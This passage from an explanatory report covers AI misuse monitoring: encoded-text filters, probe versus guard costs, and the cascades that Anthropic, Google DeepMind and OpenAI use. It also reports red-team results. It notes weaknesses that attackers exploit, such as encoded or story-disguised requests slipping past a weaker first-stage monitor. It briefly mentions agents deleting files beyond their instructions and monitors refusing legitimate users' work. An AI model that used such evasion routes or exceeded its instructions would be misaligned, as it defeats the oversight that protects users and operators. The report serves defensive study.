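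The character-counting filter in *Broken-Token* can enforce such a rule with little compute. It flags text that averages fewer than roughly 2.7 to 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer. On about 20,000 English prompts and their encoded versions, it was over 99% accurate for each of five encodings, and it could detect encoded passages as short as about three tokens.

Even with that accuracy, the filter may raise many false alarms. For each tokenizer, accuracy was exactly the same on four of the five encodings, which suggests that most errors were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. If so, the filter flagged about 0.4% to 1.2% of ordinary English prompts, several times the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed. Blocking harmless encoded text would add to these false alarms. If more than one in a thousand harmless conversations contains encoded text, blocking all of it would exceed Anthropic's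 limit even with a perfect detector. *Broken-Token* does not measure how often legitimate users send such text.

The burden would also be heavier for some users than others. Programmers regularly work with Base64 in emails, web pages and error logs. Security staff need to ask what a suspicious encoded script does, so their legitimate requests are both encoded and likely to contain something harmful. Both groups can often decode the text with another tool first, but that removes part of the reason for asking the model.

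Speakers of rare languages have no such workaround. Yang and colleagues report that Zulu, like Base64 and shift ciphers, scores as improbable on a filter that measures how far text departs from natural English. They had to leave Perspective API, a moderation service, out of their comparison because it rejects languages it wasn't trained on. Counting characters per token can cause the same problem, since tokenizers cut less common languages into short pieces. Qwen's tokenizer uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, and about one in Mandarin. *Broken-Token* uses a second tokenizer to recognise scripts such as Arabic and Chinese, but this wouldn't distinguish Zulu or Swahili from encoded English, because all three use the Latin alphabet. An operator who blocks unusual text may therefore refuse some people whenever they write in their own language.

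## What the placements cost and how deployed systems combine them

A monitor has to read every message, and nearly all messages are harmless, so cost limits where an operator can place one. Large developers therefore run a cheap monitor on all traffic and a better one on the small share that looks suspicious. Anthropic and OpenAI have described deployed systems of this kind, and Google DeepMind has tested a similar design for its Gemini models.

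### Compute per token

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference in cost with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. They take the 27-billion-parameter model to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe on every layer needs:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate guard model does about two operations for each of its parameters. If an operator built one from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, it would need:

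2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

The guard therefore uses about 21,000 times as much compute as the probe. Even a guard with 0.6 billion parameters, the size of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, would use about 3,000 times as much.

The amount of computation also depends on how many tokens the monitor reads. Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens, the reasoning trace 2,000 and the answer 500. By the same estimates, the 27-billion-parameter model would do 162 trillion operations on the whole exchange. The table compares each monitor's computation with that total.

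| Monitor | Tokens read | Operations | Share of the model's own compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard on the prompt | 500 | 4 trillion | 2.5% |
| Guard on the prompt and answer | 1,000 | 8 trillion | 4.9% |
| Guard on the trace | 2,000 | 16 trillion | 9.9% |
| Guard on everything | 3,000 | 24 trillion | 14.8% |
| Probe on everything | 3,000 | 1.1 billion | 0.0007% |

These figures leave out the part of the compute that grows with the length of the conversation. They also apply only to a guard that gives its verdict immediately. A guard that reasons first has to generate tokens as well as read them.

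A trace monitor uses a lot of compute because traces are often longer than answers. OpenAI publishes no compute figure for the monitor that reads GPT-6 Astra's traces, but says running it on all external tool use has a "significant compute cost".

### Reusing the model's own layers

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%. The paper tests whether a classifier can avoid most of this added cost by reusing the protected model's computation.

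One of their methods retrains only a copy of the model's final layer. The protected model processes the prompt, followed by a short question about whether the prompt is harmful. The classifier shares every layer with the model except the last, where it uses the copy, which the researchers trained to answer "harmful" or "not". The original layer stays the same, so the classifier can't change how the model answers users.

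The table compares this method with three probes. For scale, the researchers also trained separate models that cost 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the protected model.

| Classifier | Cost relative to the protected model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activations | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% model |
| Probe with a running average of scores | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
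| Probe after an appended question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% model |

The compute figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute are only illustrative, because the real figures depend on confidential details of Claude's design. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one, apparently because the activations that reached the final layer already contained most of the information the classifier needed.

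All these classifiers read only the prompt. Input tokens make up most of what the models process, so the researchers considered it more urgent to reduce the compute used to read them. They tested the classifiers on about 6,500 harmful prompts related to biological weapons, many of them disguised in ways that the training data didn't include. The training data did include ciphers, but the study doesn't report results for encoded prompts separately.

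Sharing the model's computation can also save time. A probe that monitors the answer can score each token as the model produces it, whereas a separate guard needs at least one more pass. The appended question reduces this advantage when the probe monitors the prompt, because the model has to process the extra tokens.

### Using a cheap monitor as a screen

A cascade sends only suspicious cases to its expensive monitor. If f is the share of harmless traffic that the cheap monitor passes on, the cost is:

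total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Suppose the first stage is a probe that uses 0.1% as much compute as the protected model, and the second is a classifier that uses as much as the model. If the probe sends 5% of traffic to the classifier, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1% of the model's compute. In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the best cascades used less than a tenth of the compute of their strongest classifier, with little loss of accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues also studied cascades that begin with a probe, in 2025.

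Using a text classifier as the screen takes more compute. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built before their production version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The screen accounted for about 77% of that total, and nearly all of its compute went to harmless conversations.

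In any such cascade, the second stage never checks what the first stage lets through. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may therefore need to fool only the weaker monitor. If the first stage is a small text classifier that cannot decode a cipher, an encoded request may never reach the larger classifier behind it. A probe is a more promising first stage for such requests because it can respond to a meaning that the protected model has decoded.

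### Anthropic's production cascade

The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe protects Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model responds.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the raw scores of both monitors and refuses the exchange if the result is too high.

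The combined score is:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The text classifier can overrule the probe, but only if it is confident enough. Suppose the system refuses any request with a final score above zero, and the probe gives a chemistry teacher's question a 3. If the classifier gives it −4, the final score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, and the system answers. If the classifier gives it −3, the final score is 0.30, and the system refuses.

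Anthropic measured the system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the monitors scored live traffic without affecting it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. For a million exchanges, this means:

| Stage | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Read by the probe | 1,000,000 |
| Passed by the probe alone | 945,000 |
| Sent to the text classifier | 55,000 |
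| Passed after both scores | 54,500 |
| Refused | 500 |

The system clears more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalates. If the probe made the final decision at the same threshold, it would refuse 55,000 exchanges. The second stage lets Anthropic set the probe's threshold low enough to catch more attacks without refusing every harmless conversation the probe flags.

Some of the 500 refused exchanges may have been harmful, so the 0.05% is not a false positive rate. It also does not measure how many harmful requests were among the 999,500 that passed.

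Since the probe uses almost no compute, the system uses roughly 5.5% as much compute as running the text classifier on everything. The earlier two-stage system used 43% as much, so the probe-based system should need about one-eighth of its compute, which matches the reported saving. Cunningham and colleagues put the probe-based system's compute at 3.5% of that of the older system with separate input and output filters. If those filters added about 23% to the compute needed to run a model, as Anthropic's 2025 version did, the new system would add less than 1%.

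### Why a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% of attacks will get past both if their misses are independent, but 10% will if they always miss the same attacks. An operator therefore benefits from combining monitors that make different mistakes, even if one is weaker.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how the probe, a Haiku 4.5 classifier and a smaller text classifier ranked recorded attacks. The Haiku classifier's ranking was closer to the smaller classifier's than to the probe's. Averaging the Haiku classifier's scores with the probe's stopped more attacks than averaging them with the smaller classifier's, and used less compute. They chose the best weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for testing, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it is. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the pair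 that included the probe.

The most likely explanation is that the monitors work from different information. Each text classifier has to interpret the conversation itself, and both were trained on the same examples. The probe was trained on much the same data, but it reads the activations a larger model produces while answering. If that model decodes a request that the text classifiers cannot, only the probe has access to the meaning. A text classifier can in turn correct some of the probe's false alarms on harmless science.

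A cascade can be more accurate than its strongest monitor when its monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found this at some thresholds, even without combining the two scores. They think the lightweight screen cleared many harmless prompts that the more compute-intensive classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones. They caution that the advantage may disappear if attackers can easily find prompts that never trigger the screen.

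### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and failed on at least one of the eight target questions. This is about 5 vulnerabilities per million attempts, compared with 18.7 for the separate filters.

This rate is very uncertain because it is based on one event, and one more discovery would have doubled it. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the older system's rate. If the two systems were equally robust, a result this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time, according to a binomial test like the one for the exchange classifier.

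The result is good evidence that vulnerabilities were rare under these conditions, because testers would have found about ten if the true rate were much higher, such as 50 per million. It is only weak evidence that the new system is more robust than the old one.

The count also depends on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no universal method against the earlier two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The red-teaming tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probe contributed or how well the system handles encoded requests in particular.

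The savings are better established than the gain in robustness, because they follow from the small share of traffic that reaches the second stage, which Anthropic measured over a month of live use. Anthropic may since have changed the configuration for later models.

### Gemini probes and million-token prompts

Google DeepMind built its probes for harder traffic, in which a prompt can be as long as several software projects. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from activations at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes used only activations from the prompt. The findings informed the misuse probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

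Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. If 100 harmful tokens each score 5 and every other token scores −1, the average over a 200-token prompt is 2, which a probe could easily flag. Over a million-token prompt, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful tokens.

A probe can avoid this by using the highest token score instead of the average, but a harmless prompt with a million tokens then has a million chances to produce a high score. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations did not fit in the memory of Google's chips.

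Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Their MultiMax design has several scoring rules, called heads, and adds up each head's highest score. Another design, the rolling attention probe, averages the scores v_j within each window of ten tokens, using learned weights α_j that give more influence to the most relevant tokens:

window score = Σ α_j · v_j / Σ α_j

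The probe's score comes from the highest-scoring window, so a short harmful passage can stand out in a long prompt and one odd token has less influence. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs, to generate designs.

The table shows some of the results. An ordinary attention probe also uses learned weights, but averages over the whole prompt. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the prompt.

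| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
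| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The new designs largely solved the long-prompt problem without training on long prompts. The linear probe with a running average caught more attacks in several columns of the results table, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rolling attention probe flagged 11% of these conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 20%.

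The new probes had more trouble with multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become harmful over several messages. The rolling attention probe missed about a quarter of them, partly because the researchers set its threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

The last column is the closest to the problem of disguised requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and the researchers kept only cases in which the target model's reply was harmful. The rolling attention probe missed 42.5% of these cases, compared with 2.4% of known jailbreaks. A monitor has to infer each request from the story around it but does not need a key to decode it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attacks adapted to the monitor. They did not test whether reading more layers or the model's answer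 would help, though they consider probes on outputs an important next step.

They also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, the probe cannot refuse an exchange without a second check.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error rate than either monitor alone. It could also do better than Flash alone for about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the accuracy improvement is uncertain, but the saving is large enough to matter even without one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, did no better than Flash as the second stage.

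### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier determines whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides which category of biological risk the generated response belongs to and whether the user may see it. This "reasoning monitor" applies its own reasoning to what GPT-5 wrote, which is different from trace monitoring. OpenAI lists user messages, calls to external tools and the final output as the material that the system scans, but not GPT-5's reasoning trace.

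The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar design for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with activation classifiers added. The card also describes a separate monitor that does read the trace.

| Monitor | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifiers | Messages, as text and through activations | Send sensitive topics to the safety reasoner |
| Safety reasoner | The generated response | Blocks responses that pose a high risk |
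| Activation classifiers, in higher-risk uses | Activations while the model responds | Pause the answer until another check decides whether it is harmful |
| Misalignment monitor | The trace, actions, inputs and outputs | Can pause or end the conversation |

The misalignment monitor checks whether an agent is exceeding its user's instructions, for example by deleting files without permission. Like LlamaFirewall's auditor, it is not designed to catch users who ask for something harmful, although a decoded request might appear in the trace it reads. It runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI doesn't run it on one older API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

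*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. These may help most when both the question and the answer are encoded, because a text-based first tier may then send nothing to the reasoner, even if the reasoner could have judged the response well. In GPT-6 Astra, a flag from any topic classifier is enough to send the exchange to the reasoner, so an activation classifier can catch what a text classifier misses. OpenAI reports no test of this on encoded requests.

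A topic classifier also has an easier task than Anthropic's probe, which has to detect signs of an attack. It is usually easier to tell whether a question concerns viruses than whether the person asking has bad intentions. But the classifier sends every virologist's questions to the second tier, which has to separate them from dangerous ones.

OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* that these checks may slow, pause or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long agent tasks that don't appear to involve security. For accounts it considers high-risk, the company gives its monitors more of the surrounding context and has the model refuse a wider range of requests.

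OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November 2026. Outside testing confirms that the newer model still has separate biological classifiers around it, but the details of each tier may differ from the September description.

### What outsiders cannot repeat

The 5.5% escalation rate and 0.05% refusal rate for Anthropic's cascade depend on the traffic sent to Claude, which only Anthropic has. Public collections such as WildChat are an imperfect substitute, since Anthropic's exchange classifier refused a smaller share of real traffic than of WildChat. Google's tests also used samples of its own users' prompts.

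Anthropic publishes the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 but not the two thresholds that determine what the system escalates and refuses. OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report because they could help attackers. This precaution is reasonable, but it means an outsider who builds the same design may get a different balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

Outsiders also can't run a probe on Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 Astra without access to the models' activations. They can test the same design on open models, as He and colleagues did with Anthropic's probe. Those results can support or weaken the case for the general method, but they can't confirm how well a particular company's probe works.

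Tests of a finished product, such as those for the AI Security Leaderboard, don't show which layer stopped an attack. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave selected testers feedback on blocking decisions at different stages. It also let SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, test the model with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and 4.7% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 0.78. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 1%, a gap of 0.65. Astra, the newer model, was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it also refused more of the harmless ones.

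SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of the model with full safeguards, with the biological classifiers disabled, and with neither those classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards. In a test that asked for help evading screening, an early version rarely refused when the classifiers were off. Versions with full production safeguards refused every time, so someone testing only those would not have known that the model's own safeguards had failed. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.
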